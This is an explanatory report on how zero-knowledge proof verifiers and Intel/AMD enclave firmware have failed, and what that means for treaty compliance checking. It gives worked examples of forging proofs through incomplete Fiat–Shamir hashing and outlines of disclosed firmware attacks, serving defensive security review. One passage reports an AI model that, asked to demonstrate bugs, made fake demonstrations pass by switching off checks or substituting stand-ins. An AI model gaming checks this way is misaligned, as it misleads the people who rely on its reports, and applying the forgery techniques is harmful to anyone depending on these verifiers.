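Many proof systems are first designed as a conversation. The prover commits to some values, the verifier replies with a random question, and the prover answers. The *Fiat–Shamir method* removes the conversation by having the prover compute each question as a hash of what came before, so that anyone can check the proof later. The method is safe only if the prover can't choose anything that matters after seeing the question.

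Take a proof that is valid only if two numbers, u and v, are both 0. In a real system each stands for a long expression, and the verifier saves work by drawing a random r and testing both at once:

u + r·v = 0

Use the field of 97 elements again, and suppose a dishonest prover has committed to u = 5 and v = 3. The test passes only if r = 63, because 5 + 63 × 3 = 194 = 2 × 97. For the other 96 values of r the prover fails. (It could also start over with new numbers until it got a lucky r, which is why real systems draw r from an enormous range.)

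Now let r be a hash. If the hash covers both u and v, changing either of them changes r unpredictably, and the prover is no better off than before. If a programmer leaves v out, the prover can fix u = 5, compute r, and then find a suitable v with one division. If r is 20, for example, v = 24 works, since 5 + 20 × 24 = 485 = 5 × 97. The verifier accepts, although neither u nor v is 0.

So every value in the final equation has to go into the hash before the verifier derives the question that tests it. The exceptions are values that are themselves answers to a question, such as what a polynomial equals at a random point, because they can't go in beforehand. For these, the hash must include the commitment to the polynomial, and the verifier must check the answer against that commitment. *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022), by the security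 firm Trail of Bits, gives the rule of thumb that the hash should include all public values in the statement and all public values computed during the proof. The firm had just found seven code libraries that broke this rule.

Three years later, a verifier on Solana, a large public blockchain, was found to break the rule. The verifier, called the ZK ElGamal Proof program, checks the proofs that accompany transfers with encrypted amounts. On 16 April 2025 a researcher known as LonelySloth reported that the program left some components of a proof out of the hash. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, a forger could have created unlimited tokens of the affected type or withdrawn them from any account. Engineers wrote a patch, then a second one for a similar fault elsewhere in the code, and had both running on most of the network within about two days. The program had been audited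 before the flaw was reported, and outside security firms reviewed both patches.

On 10 June a zkSecurity researcher reported another omission in the same program, this time in the proof for transfer fees. A transfer can carry a fee that is a percentage of the amount, up to a fixed cap, and the sender must prove that the encrypted fee equals either the percentage or the cap without revealing which. In this type of proof, the question is split into two parts that must add up to the whole. The prover picks one part itself, which lets it fake one alternative, but the remaining part forces it to prove the other honestly. Programmers are used to questions that come from the verifier and need no hashing, but here part of the question came from the prover. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains that the verifier used that part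 in its final equation without hashing it first, much like v in the example. The fix added one line of code.

This time, besides patching the flaw, Solana's developers disabled confidential transfers on 11 June and the whole proof program on 19 June. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) on the second flaw reports no known exploit and almost no money at risk, since none of the major stablecoins that had prepared for the feature had switched it on for customers. A public audit contest followed, and Code4rena's *Solana Foundation* (2025) lists no finding of high or medium severity. Two zkSecurity consultants spent four weeks on the same code and found nothing serious either. Solana Compass reports that the feature came back on 17 June 2026, after a year offline.

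### One omission in six systems

Solana's verifier might have been one team's bad luck. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) makes that hard to believe. The security firm found the same class of omission in six proof systems from different teams, most of them zkVMs:

| System | Values missing from the hash | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Jolt (a16z) | The prover's claims about the values of its polynomials | 3 October 2025 |
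| Nexus | The subtotals that each component contributes to a consistency check | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M (Kakarot Labs) | The program's public data, including its output | 31 October 2025 |
| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | 29 December 2025 |
| Expander (Polyhedra) | Public inputs | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno (Scroll) | Claimed results for memory reads, writes and table lookups | 5 March 2026 |

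In Cairo-M, Binius64 and Expander, the missing values were part of the public statement. A prover could have fixed the rest of the proof first and then looked for a false statement to fit it. In the other three systems the missing values were intermediate claims, but a prover could still get a false statement accepted. As a demonstration, OtterSec invited readers to get Jolt and Nexus to accept a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. No known theft resulted from the flaws OtterSec found or from those in Solana's program.

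OtterSec blames the recurrence partly on the literature. Academic papers usually describe a conversation between prover and verifier, prove it secure, and mention only briefly that Fiat–Shamir can remove the conversation, so each programmer has to work out what to hash. Modern systems also consist of layers, and the author of each layer can assume that a neighbouring one has done the hashing. Every hash takes time, so programmers are under pressure to leave out values that look harmless. Tests with an honest prover also pass despite the bug, as they did with Orchard's circuit.

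A safer design sends everything from prover to verifier through one channel that hashes each value on arrival. Binius64 was built around such a channel and still had the flaw, because the verifier already has the public inputs, so they aren't sent in the proof.

Trail of Bits suggests a different remedy, test vectors, which are worked examples from a correct implementation that others must reproduce exactly. Ordinary tests miss an omitted value because the prover and verifier in one project usually both leave it out, so the verifier still accepts the prover's proofs. With a test vector, a verifier that left out a value would compute different questions from those in the worked example and reject it. But test vectors require a written specification of exactly which values go into the hash and in what order, and most proof systems had none when Trail of Bits made the suggestion in 2022.

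Complete hashing may not be enough in theory either, because the standard security argument treats the hash as if it were truly random. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that Fiat–Shamir can fail for GKR, a standard protocol that Ceno and Expander build on. Earlier failures had all involved protocols designed to fail. Bruce Schneier calls the new cases still highly contrived and expects no practical attacks (*New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier on Security). That is reassuring for a cryptocurrency, but a treaty gives a little more cause for concern, because the state that might cheat also helps to write the program whose runs it will prove, and could try to contrive such a case.

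### A value that the verifier took on trust

Dusk Network is a blockchain for private payments, and its coins were worth about $60 million in total when OtterSec examined its verifier in February 2026. The payment circuit was correct and checked that the payer owned existing coins and that the amounts balanced. Sheoran and Wik explain in *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* that these checks gave no protection because the verifier let the prover decide what the circuit was.

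PLONK, the proof system, arranges a circuit as a table of rows and uses one general equation for all of them. Fixed numbers called *selectors* act as switches that determine what each row demands. In simplified form:

m·(a·b) + s·(a + b) − o = 0

With m = 1 and s = 0 the row requires o = a·b, and with m = 0 and s = 1 it requires o = a + b. The selectors are public and define the circuit, and the verifying key contains commitments to them. If a prover could choose them, it could make a multiplication row fit any result. For example, a row with a = 3, b = 4 and o = 24 breaks the rule for multiplication but satisfies the equation if m = 2.

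Instead of checking every row, the verifier checks a single combined equation at a random point, which requires the value of each selector there. In Dusk's design, the prover supplied four of these values. The verifier should have checked them against the commitments in its own key, as it did with eleven other values from the prover, but it didn't. It did hash them, but this didn't help because the prover chose them after it knew the random point and nothing tested whether they were correct. In a test on a private network, the researchers created 2,000 coins from nothing and sent 1,337 of them to an honest wallet, which showed them as confirmed.

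At least three audits had covered parts of Dusk's software in 2023 and 2024, including one of the proof library itself. Sheoran and Wik think reviewers missed the flaw because the selectors belong to the verifier in the textbook version of PLONK, so a reviewer who knows that version sees nothing to check. They propose listing every value that the final equation uses and confirming that the verifier either computed it or checked it against a commitment. Consensys's proof library, gnark, avoids the problem by never taking selector values from the prover.

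OtterSec reported the flaw on 13 February, and Dusk's developers committed a fix the next day and released it publicly on 27 February. In 2022 Trail of Bits had found a similar flaw in the library, which did not hash the public inputs. Dusk Network's *PLONK Critical Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* describes that repair, which closed one way for a prover to choose a value late but left the selectors exposed. In August 2026, Dusk Network (2026) listed further changes, which check keys, points and stored values before the verifier uses them.

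Sheoran and Wik also found a related bug in Jellyfish, a library from Espresso Systems. One of its modes used 15 extra values but hashed only six of them before drawing the next question. As far as they know, nobody was using that mode in production.

Code that runs inside a zkVM can make the same mistake. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that an AI auditor found a library for OpenVM whose pairing-check routine accepted a helper value from the prover without testing it properly. OpenVM's own proof system was sound, but any program that relied on the routine could accept a false result. A program that checks treaty compliance would probably import libraries too, and could inherit bugs from them.

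### One reference verifier for two states

If two states inspect each other, the simplest arrangement is for them to agree on one reference verifier and each compile and run its own copy. This protects them against tampering but not against a bug in the verifier, which would be in both copies. Either state could exploit the bug, and an international body that ran a third copy to settle a dispute would accept the same false proof. Separately written verifiers would help, though separate teams can make the same mistake, as happened in the six systems.

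Developers can copy faults from published designs into their code long before any treaty depends on it. The original paper on Bulletproofs, a method for proving that a hidden number lies within a range, recommended an incomplete hash, and the mistake went uncorrected for more than four years. Trail of Bits' *The Frozen Heart vulnerability in Bulletproofs* (2022) names three libraries that followed this advice, and the firm could not reach the maintainers of two of them. A year after the paper was corrected, the same fault turned up in Incognito, a private payment network that used range proofs to stop amounts from wrapping around the field. Trail of Bits' *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have led to the theft* (2023) explains that forgers could have created money without anyone noticing. Incognito's developers fixed the fault in a day, but their first patch caused a temporary network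 outage.

Faults also spread through shared components. SP1, Succinct's zkVM, had a bug because Plonky3, a library it depends on, omitted a check, according to Blockworks' *Succinct's SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security*. At least one public code collection that developers use as a starting point still contained the unfinished Groth16 key after FoomCash lost its money.

An agreement would also have to say how the reference verifier can be changed. Negotiators like to keep technical annexes unchanged, but a verifier that never changes keeps any flaws discovered later. Suppose they had settled on SP1 version 6.0.0. In April 2026 GitLab's *CVE-2026-40323* (2026) recorded that a component of that version, which compresses proofs by proving that other proofs are valid, could accept proofs that SP1's ordinary verifier would reject. In October Succinct announced a flaw in the ordinary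 verifier as well, affecting every version from 6.0.0 to 6.8.0. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* explains that the verifier did not check whether the declared dimensions of some data matched the data in the proof. The inspected state can read such notices too, so a treaty that needs months to approve an update would leave the inspecting state relying on a verifier with a publicly known flaw, as FoomCash was.

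The inspecting state could have made the October repair alone, since it only added a check to the verifier. But the prover and the verifier must hash the same values, so repairing an incomplete hash requires the inspected state to update its software too, and it learns from the request what was wrong. Dusk's repair also changed both programs, because the prover had to start supplying evidence for the four values.

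The inspecting state should keep every proof it receives, because some of these flaws allow forgeries that can be detected later. Selectors are public, so anyone with Dusk's old proofs could compute the four values and compare them with what each prover supplied. This kind of check generally isn't possible with an unfinished Groth16 key, because a careful forger can make a proof that looks like an honest one. The inspecting state would then need a new proof made from the old records, as it would after a flaw in the circuit.

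## How common these bugs are and how many the tools find

The flaws in Orchard, Dusk and the other systems were found one at a time, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Nobody knows what share of the proof circuits in use is faulty. Researchers have instead counted reported bugs and tested how many known bugs the automatic tools can find.

### The bugs reported up to 2024

Chaliasos and colleagues made the first large count. They collected 141 vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2024, with 101 from security audits, 16 from public disclosures and 24 from the bug trackers of popular projects. Of these, 99 were in circuits, 23 in provers and verifiers, 13 in the surrounding application code and 6 in compilers. In 124 cases the bug threatened soundness.

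Missing constraints accounted for 95 of the 99 circuit bugs. In 34 of the 99, the developer mistranslated ordinary program logic into equations. In another 25, the developer left an input unconstrained, sometimes on the assumption that another part of the system would check it. Only 14 came from computing a value and forgetting to constrain it, which is the mistake in Orchard.

The split between layers partly reflects where people looked. Audits supplied 86 of the 99 circuit bugs, while all 6 compiler bugs came from bug trackers. Clients usually hire auditors to read their own circuits, so the auditors have little reason to examine the compiler. Chaliasos and colleagues also warn that public reports favour the kinds of bug that people commonly detect. In 2024 they knew of no publicly disclosed attack on a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs. Since then thieves have robbed Veil Cash and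 FoomCash, and Kolozyan and colleagues mention a further attack that took about $2.1 million from Aztec Connect, another blockchain project.

The closest figure to a rate in the 2024 study is 70 percent, the share of its audit reports (75 of 107) that described serious faults specific to proof systems. The other 32 described faults of other kinds, which suggests that the researchers left out reports with no serious findings. If so, the share among all audited projects is lower, by an unknown amount.

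### Six tools and seventy known flaws

In July 2026 Kolozyan and colleagues published a test of six automatic tools on 70 real flaws in circuits written in Circom, the language that most of the tools can read. They started from the 29 Circom bugs in the 2024 collection and added serious ones from later audits and disclosures. Each tool ran on a small file containing only the faulty part, and again on the whole project as it stood before the repair, with ten minutes for each attempt. Only 56 of the flaws could be tested in the whole project, because the other projects no longer compiled.

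At least one tool found 32 of the 70 flaws in isolation (45.7 percent) and 11 of the 56 in whole projects (19.6 percent). These percentages cover different sets of flaws, which makes the drop look larger than it is. Of the 56 flaws that could be tested both ways, the tools found 20 in isolation and 11 in whole projects, or 45 percent fewer.

| Root cause | Found in isolation | Found in the whole project |
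|---|---|---|
| Input left unconstrained | 10 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Logic mistranslated into constraints | 9 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Component reused unsafely | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| Value assigned but not constrained | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Flawed circuit design | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Field arithmetic | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Specification wrongly implemented | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Other programming errors | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

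Most of the tools look for circuits that allow two outputs for one input, which requires no information about what the circuit is for. To detect a badly designed circuit that allows only one output, but the wrong one, a tool needs a specification of the correct output. Some tools accept a specification, but the researchers ran them only in modes that need no human help.

In many of the misses, the tool failed to finish its analysis. CIVER, which tries to prove properties of the equations, found 20 of the isolated flaws but stopped with an error on 26 and ran out of time on 14. Circomspect, which looks for suspicious patterns in the source code, never ran out of time but found only one of the flaws.

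Kolozyan and colleagues did not count false alarms, though they noticed that Circomspect and another tool, Ecne, raised many. A tool that flagged every line of every circuit would therefore have scored 70 out of 70. Their results don't carry over to other languages, such as the halo2 framework that Orchard uses. They show that tools perform differently outside the test sets their inventors chose, which is a reason for caution about the newer tools described below.

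The same team surveyed 48 practitioners, of the 200 they had contacted, mostly through personal channels. Manual review was still the most common method, reported by 79 percent of developers and 83 percent of auditors. Only 12 respondents were auditors, so one person's answer changes an auditor percentage by about eight points. Seventy percent of respondents said that tools cover underconstrained circuits adequately, which is hard to reconcile with 11 finds in 56 projects, unless they were thinking of AI models, which the question included. Only 25 percent thought that tools cover Fiat–Shamir mistakes adequately, 15 percent other proof-system faults, and 5 percent mistakes in connecting a proof system to its application. Most of the verifier failures of 2025 and 2026 belong to these three groups.

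### False witnesses for compilers

LIEZZ, the tool that found the compiler bugs reported in *Lie to Me*, looks for constraints lost during compilation by giving circuit software a witness that it should reject. Changing a witness at random works poorly because the change usually breaks some unrelated constraint, so the software rejects the witness even when another constraint is missing. LIEZZ instead builds the witness by combining two honest runs of the same program.

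One of the bugs LIEZZ found was in Noir, a circuit language. The test program multiplied a fixed curve point by its input. A flag recorded whether the result was the point at infinity, the curve's equivalent of 0, and the program returned 123 if the flag was set and 42 otherwise. An honest run returns 42 for input 1 and 123 for input 0. LIEZZ combined the input 1 and the point's coordinates from the first run with the flag and the output 123 from the second. Noir accepted the combination, even though input 1 should give 42, because no equation linked the flag to the coordinates. Noir's developers have since added that link.

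LIEZZ found 13 bugs in four sets of tools (Circom, Corset, gnark and Noir), and 7 of them could let a false proof through. One earned a $70,000 reward. In that bug, Noir's compiler produced correct constraints but the prover software weakened them in a later step, so checking the compiler's output would not have revealed it.

If LIEZZ finds no bugs, that is only weak evidence that there are none. The researchers tested whether it could rediscover bugs it had already caught, giving it ten runs of a week each per bug. It found two of the soundness bugs in every run and the Noir flag in nine, typically after three days. It found one other bug only once and missed another in all ten runs. Circuzz, an older tool that uses only honest runs, exposed none of these soundness failures in the same time.

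LIEZZ can also miss some bugs however long it runs. Noir's compiler sometimes deleted a conversion between number types, which changed the program before any witness existed. Both honest runs then came from the altered program, so LIEZZ had no correct output to compare them with. It detected the bug only because some of the altered programs crashed. LIEZZ would miss the overflowing counter in the hypothetical checking program for a similar reason, because the source code itself specifies the wrong total.

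### Testers for zkVMs

A zkVM can be checked against the RISC-V manual, which defines what every instruction must do. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* describes BEAK, a tester built on a list of 60 requirements that its designers drew from the manual and from the way proof systems encode numbers. BEAK generates programs that trigger edge cases, such as division by zero, and compares the results with those of a trusted simulator. It then alters the witness at the step where the case occurs.

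One bug in its test set came from OpenVM, which stored a 12-bit number in two pieces, so that 4,095 became 255 + 15 × 256. The second piece of a 12-bit number cannot exceed 15, but the circuit did not check this requirement. A dishonest prover could put 31 there, and the zkVM would calculate with 255 + 31 × 256 = 8,191 instead of 4,095.

BEAK found 25 of 37 known bugs in six widely used zkVMs. An earlier tester, Arguzz, found 5 of them with the same time and hardware, although its developers had reported 11 of the 37. BEAK caught all 9 bugs that show up as a wrong result or a crash, but only 16 of the 28 that let a prover cheat undetected. It found all 21 known bugs in Jolt, Nexus and OpenVM, but only 4 of 16 in SP1, Pico and RISC Zero.

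Running BEAK for longer would probably not have helped, because each of the 25 bugs it found turned up within the first 24 minutes of at least one of its five day-long runs. Of the 12 it missed, 5 required changing several values together and 7 were in parts specific to one system, such as the component of SP1 that checks other proofs. BEAK also found 14 new bugs in four of the six zkVMs, and the developers have patched them all. The same mistake appeared in three unrelated zkVMs and let a program overwrite a register that RISC-V fixes at zero.

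*Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (Takahashi, Jana and Yang, 2026) presents ZEBRA, a tool that can sometimes go further and prove that no bug exists for a given input. For a fixed program and input, exactly one record of the run should satisfy the constraints. If two do, a prover can cheat, and if none does, the zkVM rejects a correct run. ZEBRA starts with a range of possible values for each unknown cell and uses the equations to narrow it. For an instruction that adds 3 and 1, the range for the result shrinks to 4 in a correct circuit, but in a faulty one another value, such as 7, remains possible.

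Takahashi and colleagues certified 61 of 127 instructions across five zkVMs in this way, but only for the inputs they tried. The largest block of inputs that ZEBRA covered at once held 16,384 combinations, while an instruction with two 32-bit operands has about 1.8 × 10^19. Certification timed out on division and some memory instructions, and the tables that link the instructions into one run were too large to certify.

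The researchers instead searched those tables for bugs near honest runs, and they found 11 new bugs in total. In a zkVM called Valida, a prover could change which branch of a program ran next, because nothing tied the branch markers to the instruction. Arguzz ran for six hours on each system and found none of the 11. It corrupts the run and then lets honest software fill in the rest of the table, so it never tries the contradictory tables that a dishonest prover could write directly.

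Developers had confirmed 6 of the 11 bugs and fixed 3 when the paper appeared. Four of the others arise only with malformed programs, and the developers did not fix them because they assume that an ordinary compiler produced the program. Two states could make the same assumption if each compiled the agreed source itself, but not if one accepted a ready-made binary from the other.

### AI auditors

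More than 80 percent of the practitioners in the survey expected AI auditing to outperform three quarters of human security researchers within three years. Hornby used a general-purpose model to make the Orchard discovery, which gives some support to this expectation. The security firm zkSecurity has published more detail than most on what such models find and how much work they leave for people.

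Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 1*, report seven confirmed bugs in CIRCL, Cloudflare's library of advanced cryptography. Cloudflare has fixed them all. General-purpose models given instructions by experts at Chaliasos and Pham's firm found six. The firm's own AI auditor, zkao, found the seventh, the only one that Cloudflare rated critical. The models' severity ratings matched Cloudflare's on two of the seven bugs, were too high on four and were too low on one. The underrated bug was in a signature check and Cloudflare rated it high, so a reviewer who read only the findings that the models marked "critical" or "high" would have missed it.

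OpenVM was harder. Chaliasos and Pham ran two generations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI on its code. The models labelled several findings critical or high, but none was exploitable. The team then ran zkao for nine and a half hours. It returned many findings, and a quick manual review picked out one that mattered, the untested helper value in OpenVM's pairing library. OSV's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.7 out of 10 and dates the public notice to 10 June.

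A program that calls the library typically needs to know whether a product of pairings equals 1. The first part of the calculation gives a number f, and the product is 1 exactly when

f^h = 1

for a certain enormous power h. Raising f to that power inside a zkVM is very slow, so OpenVM used a published shortcut. The prover supplies two helper values, c and u, and the program checks that

f·u = c^λ

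where λ is a fixed power that is cheap to compute. The shortcut is valid only if u belongs to a particular smaller field inside the one that f comes from. OpenVM's routine rejected c = 0 but never tested u. If c is 1, the equation requires only that u be the inverse of f, and every f except 0 has an inverse. Any false pairing check could therefore pass. The inverse usually lies outside the smaller field, so the repair, which tests that three components of u are zero, blocks the forgery.

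Suppose every chip signs its usage log with a pairing-based signature, and a treaty's checking program adds up only the logs whose signatures pass. With the faulty library, the inspected state could submit invented logs, and the program would accept the signatures, find a low total and return "compliant". The zkVM would then produce a valid proof of that verdict. An enclave running the same check would probably reject the logs, because an ordinary processor can do the full calculation quickly and doesn't need the shortcut. Requiring both kinds of evidence would then expose the fault.

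People sorted the real bugs from the false reports in all of this work. zkSecurity tried to automate the sorting by asking a model to turn each of its reports into a working demonstration of the bug. Even when the bug was not real, the model produced demonstrations that ran, by switching off checks or replacing parts of the system with stand-ins. Finding what the model had changed took the staff longer than assessing the original report.

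Repeating the search also has limits. *AI meets Cryptography 3* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes 30 findings in a library from the firm Bron Labs. Chaliasos and Pham validated four in detail, and the maintainers fixed the rest before zkSecurity had time to check them. Repeated runs of one model with similar prompts kept returning much the same findings. A tenth run that finds no bugs therefore adds little assurance beyond the third, and a rival using the same model will probably get the same list.

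An audit also covers only the version that the auditors read. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) reports that a verifier used by Starknet, a blockchain holding about $400 million, left a subtotal out of its hash. OtterSec had found the same kind of omission in six other systems. The post first said that an audit by zkSecurity had missed the flaw, but an August correction explained that the audited version was sound and that developers had introduced the flaw about eleven months later while reorganising the code. Starknet lost nothing, partly because it accepts proofs only from an authorised prover. That rule would not protect a treaty, because the authorised prover would be the inspected state.

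### What to expect of a new treaty circuit

These figures come from bugs that somebody found and reported, mostly in projects whose owners had paid for an audit, so they don't give the probability that a particular circuit has a flaw. Still, two states that have just written a circuit and shown it to nobody else should expect it to contain a serious mistake. The teams in the 2024 study had money at stake and had presumably tested their work before the audits.

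A clean result from the automatic tools should not reassure the two states much. Suppose the chance of a serious flaw is 70 percent, which is probably on the high side, and that a faulty circuit contains just one. If the tools find 45.7 percent of flaws and report nothing, the chance that the circuit is faulty falls to

0.7 × 0.543 / (0.7 × 0.543 + 0.3) ≈ 0.56

At the rate for whole projects, 19.6 percent, it falls only to 65 percent.

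The true detection rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. Some developers run the tools before they hire auditors, so the flaws that reach an audit report may be the ones that are hardest to find with tools. But the collections also leave out any flaw that everyone missed, as they would have left out Orchard's before June 2026.

The studies did not address deliberate bugs. As far as anyone knows, every bug in them was an accident, but a state that helps write a treaty's circuit might add one on purpose. It could first run all the public tools and models on its draft and keep only a flaw that none of them reported. A design or specification error would be the obvious choice, because the tools found just one of nine such flaws in isolation and none in whole projects, and the definition of a training run would be new text that no earlier project had tested.

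The two states could measure their reviewers' detection rate directly instead of using a rate from other projects. Each could plant known faults in copies of the circuit and count how many the reviewers find. If the reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate is about 60 percent. If they also find 3 real faults, the circuit probably had about 5, of which about 2 remain. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, but a fault that a state had hidden carefully would be harder to find.

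## Firmware flaws in Intel and AMD enclaves

If the two states use enclaves, they depend on firmware from Intel or AMD, which neither state can change, rather than on a circuit that could contain errors. Reviewers and attackers have found flaws in both firms' firmware, some of which would let a machine's owner obtain a genuine signature on a false report.

### What the firmware does

Intel's newer enclaves depend on the TDX module, a program that runs in a protected mode of the main processor. The owner's *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines, calls on the module to create an enclave and supplies the memory. The module hashes what goes into the enclave, finalizes the hash before the enclave starts, and from then on keeps the hypervisor out. When the program inside requests an attestation, the module records the hash and the enclave's settings, and a separate Intel enclave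 signs them.

AMD chips include a *secure processor*, a small second processor that runs AMD's own firmware. It creates enclaves, hashes their code and signs their reports. It also sets up an ownership table that records who owns each page of main memory. The chip checks this table whenever anything accesses main memory, which stops the hypervisor from writing into an enclave.

Intel and AMD enclaves both have a debug setting for developers that lets the machine's owner read and change everything inside. The enclave's attestation report shows whether debugging is on, and an inspecting state would reject the report if it were. To tamper this way, the owner therefore has to turn debugging on after the report is made or falsify the report.

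In a treaty check, the inspected state owns both the machine and the records. It would gain little by reading the data, which is what cloud customers fear most from a machine's owner, but it could cheat by changing the program's total during the run or by getting a report that names the agreed program when a different one ran. Vendors' severity scores are a poor guide to this danger. Two of the flaws described below allowed forged reports but scored only 6.0 and 5.9 out of 10.

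### Three reviews of Intel's module

Google and Intel reviewed the first version of the module, TDX 1.0, in 2023. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes a second review, which took four months and ended with two weeks of joint work on site. Google and Intel reviewed the module again in mid-2025, and *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

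| Review | Main subject | Method | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | TDX 1.0 | Source code and analysis tools, without a machine that could run TDX | Several |
| Microsoft, 2024 | TDX 1.5, especially its new features | Source code, design documents and an emulator | 6, from 29 possible lines of attack |
| Google, 2026 | Changes since TDX 1.0 | Source code, a real TDX machine and Google's Gemini models | 5 |

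These counts don't show whether the module is getting safer, because Intel had fixed the bugs found earlier and version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0. Much of the new code supports live migration, which lets a cloud company move a running enclave to another machine, for example while it repairs the first one. A treaty check doesn't need this feature, but it contained four of Microsoft's six vulnerabilities and the worst of Google's five.

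Of the flaws Microsoft found, the most troubling for a treaty was a circular dependency between two enclaves. When an enclave is moved, a helper enclave holds the keys that protect its contents. A customer could trust the helper only because the main enclave's attestation identified it, but during the move only the helper protected the data used to produce that attestation. An owner who supplied both a rogue enclave and a rogue helper could have made the enclave's reports carry the hash of somebody else's program. In a treaty check, the report would then have carried Intel's genuine signature and the hash of the agreed code, while different code computed the verdict.

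Rejecting every enclave that allowed migration would not have helped, because the owner could also alter the setting that shows whether an enclave can migrate. Intel fixed the flaw by keeping the helper's identity unchanged through migration, so that a rogue helper shows up in later reports. Microsoft and Intel rated the flaw 6.0, which is medium severity.

Google's second team had better tools than its first. It built a toolkit to put the production module into unusual states on real hardware. It also used Gemini to look for places where speculative execution, in which the processor runs instructions before knowing whether they are needed, might leak the module's memory. Gemini analyzed 97 of the module's functions in about five hours and returned some 200 reports, which people took about three days to narrow to 16 distinct cases. Intel had already fixed nine, five were new, and two could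 not be exploited on existing hardware. Frama-C, a conventional analysis tool, raised several memory-safety alarms, all false.

The two later reviews did not examine two parts that everything else depends on. The first is MCHECK, Intel code that confirms the machine's configuration before TDX starts. Hania and colleagues acknowledge that the security of everything they reviewed depends on it. Swidowski and colleagues had no access to its source code and call it undocumented and complex. The second is the enclave that puts Intel's signature on the reports, so the reviews tested how the module fills in a report but not how it is signed.

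### A setting that changed after the check

Google's most serious find was CVE-2025-30513, which had a severity score of 7.9. When an enclave moves to a new machine, the module there receives the enclave's settings in several pieces and checks each piece as it arrives, including whether debugging is off. The module could pause partway through to let the machine do other work, and during the pause it still listed the enclave as not yet set up. The ordinary command for setting up a new enclave therefore still worked and could turn debugging on, and the module did not check that setting again at the end.

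Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because a property is true when the software checks it but false when the software relies on it. A customer could have verified a truthful report, sent confidential data into the enclave, and then lost all protection during a move. The machine's owner could stage the move within a single machine.

In a treaty check, the inspecting state could ask for a new report with each verdict, since a report shows only the settings at the time of signing. This would catch the simplest form of tampering but might not catch every form. Swidowski and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the captured contents to build another enclave.

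Intel's fix adds a state that marks an enclave as partway through migration, in which the module refuses the other command. Enclaves that did not allow migration were never exposed, so Google advised customers to check their reports for that setting until the fix was fully deployed. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against its customers. Intel's notice (2026) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected.

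To fix the problems Microsoft found, Intel had added a check that an arriving enclave allows migration. The 2025 flaw involved what could happen after such checks had passed. If the flaw was already in the code Microsoft's team read, the team missed it during a four-month review that concentrated on the right feature.

### Flaws in AMD's processors

AMD's enclaves have been easier to study from outside because AMD publishes more documentation and some source code. For *FABRICKED*, a test of how chips guard their internal routing, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) considered both vendors but soon gave up on Intel because its checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. The longer list of AMD flaws of this type is therefore no evidence that Intel's design is sounder.

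One AMD flaw involved *microcode*, the updatable layer that defines how the main cores carry out their instructions. A chip should accept new microcode only if AMD has signed it. In February 2025, AMD disclosed that the chip's built-in code checked this signature improperly (CVE-2024-56161), a flaw Google researchers had reported. An attacker with administrator rights, and no physical access, could load malicious microcode and then read or alter an enclave.

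AMD fixed this with new microcode and, on some models, new secure-processor firmware that lets a report show that the fix is installed. The patch restores trust as long as the inspecting state requires the fixed version and knows which chips need it. AMD's first notice left out the Zen 5 generation, which AMD added two months later, so a state that relied on the first notice would have kept accepting reports from unpatched Zen 5 machines.

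Schlüter and colleagues found a flaw, which they named Fabricked, involving the network that carries data inside the chip between the processors, main memory and devices such as graphics cards. The BIOS, the motherboard's start-up software, sets some of the routes. AMD's design treats the BIOS as untrusted, so the secure processor has to make sure that nobody can change the routes later. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to a missing check that the routes were locked.

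Without that check, the secure processor's writes to the ownership table could go elsewhere, leaving the table with its blank starting values, and the hypervisor could then get past it. Schlüter and colleagues forged attestation reports and turned on debugging in a running enclave. They needed control of the hypervisor and the BIOS but no physical access. AMD gave the flaw its score of 5.9 and had released fixes for its main server chips by the end of 2025. An inspecting state can tell whether a machine has the fix from the version number in each attestation report.

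A related flaw, Mior, became public in November 2026, and the fix for Fabricked does not address it. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers believe that the secure processor checks its writes by reading the table back, which confirms only that something stored the values. In their tests, a graphics card rather than main memory stored them, and start-up finished without errors while part of the real table remained unprotected.

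The researchers could then read and change an enclave's memory, and this worked in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious enclave's reports carry the hash of a harmless one. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a suitable device in the machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, calls it a software-only attack. That is a fair description in an AI data centre, where the machines already contain graphics cards that can serve as the device.

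The team tested one Zen 5 processor and thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected. AMD dates its new secure-processor firmware for Mior to 12 August and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform update in December. The Hacker News also covers Skyfall, a separate flaw that leaks an enclave's data to the hypervisor. In a treaty check, Skyfall would matter mainly if the verdict depended on a secret key held in the enclave.

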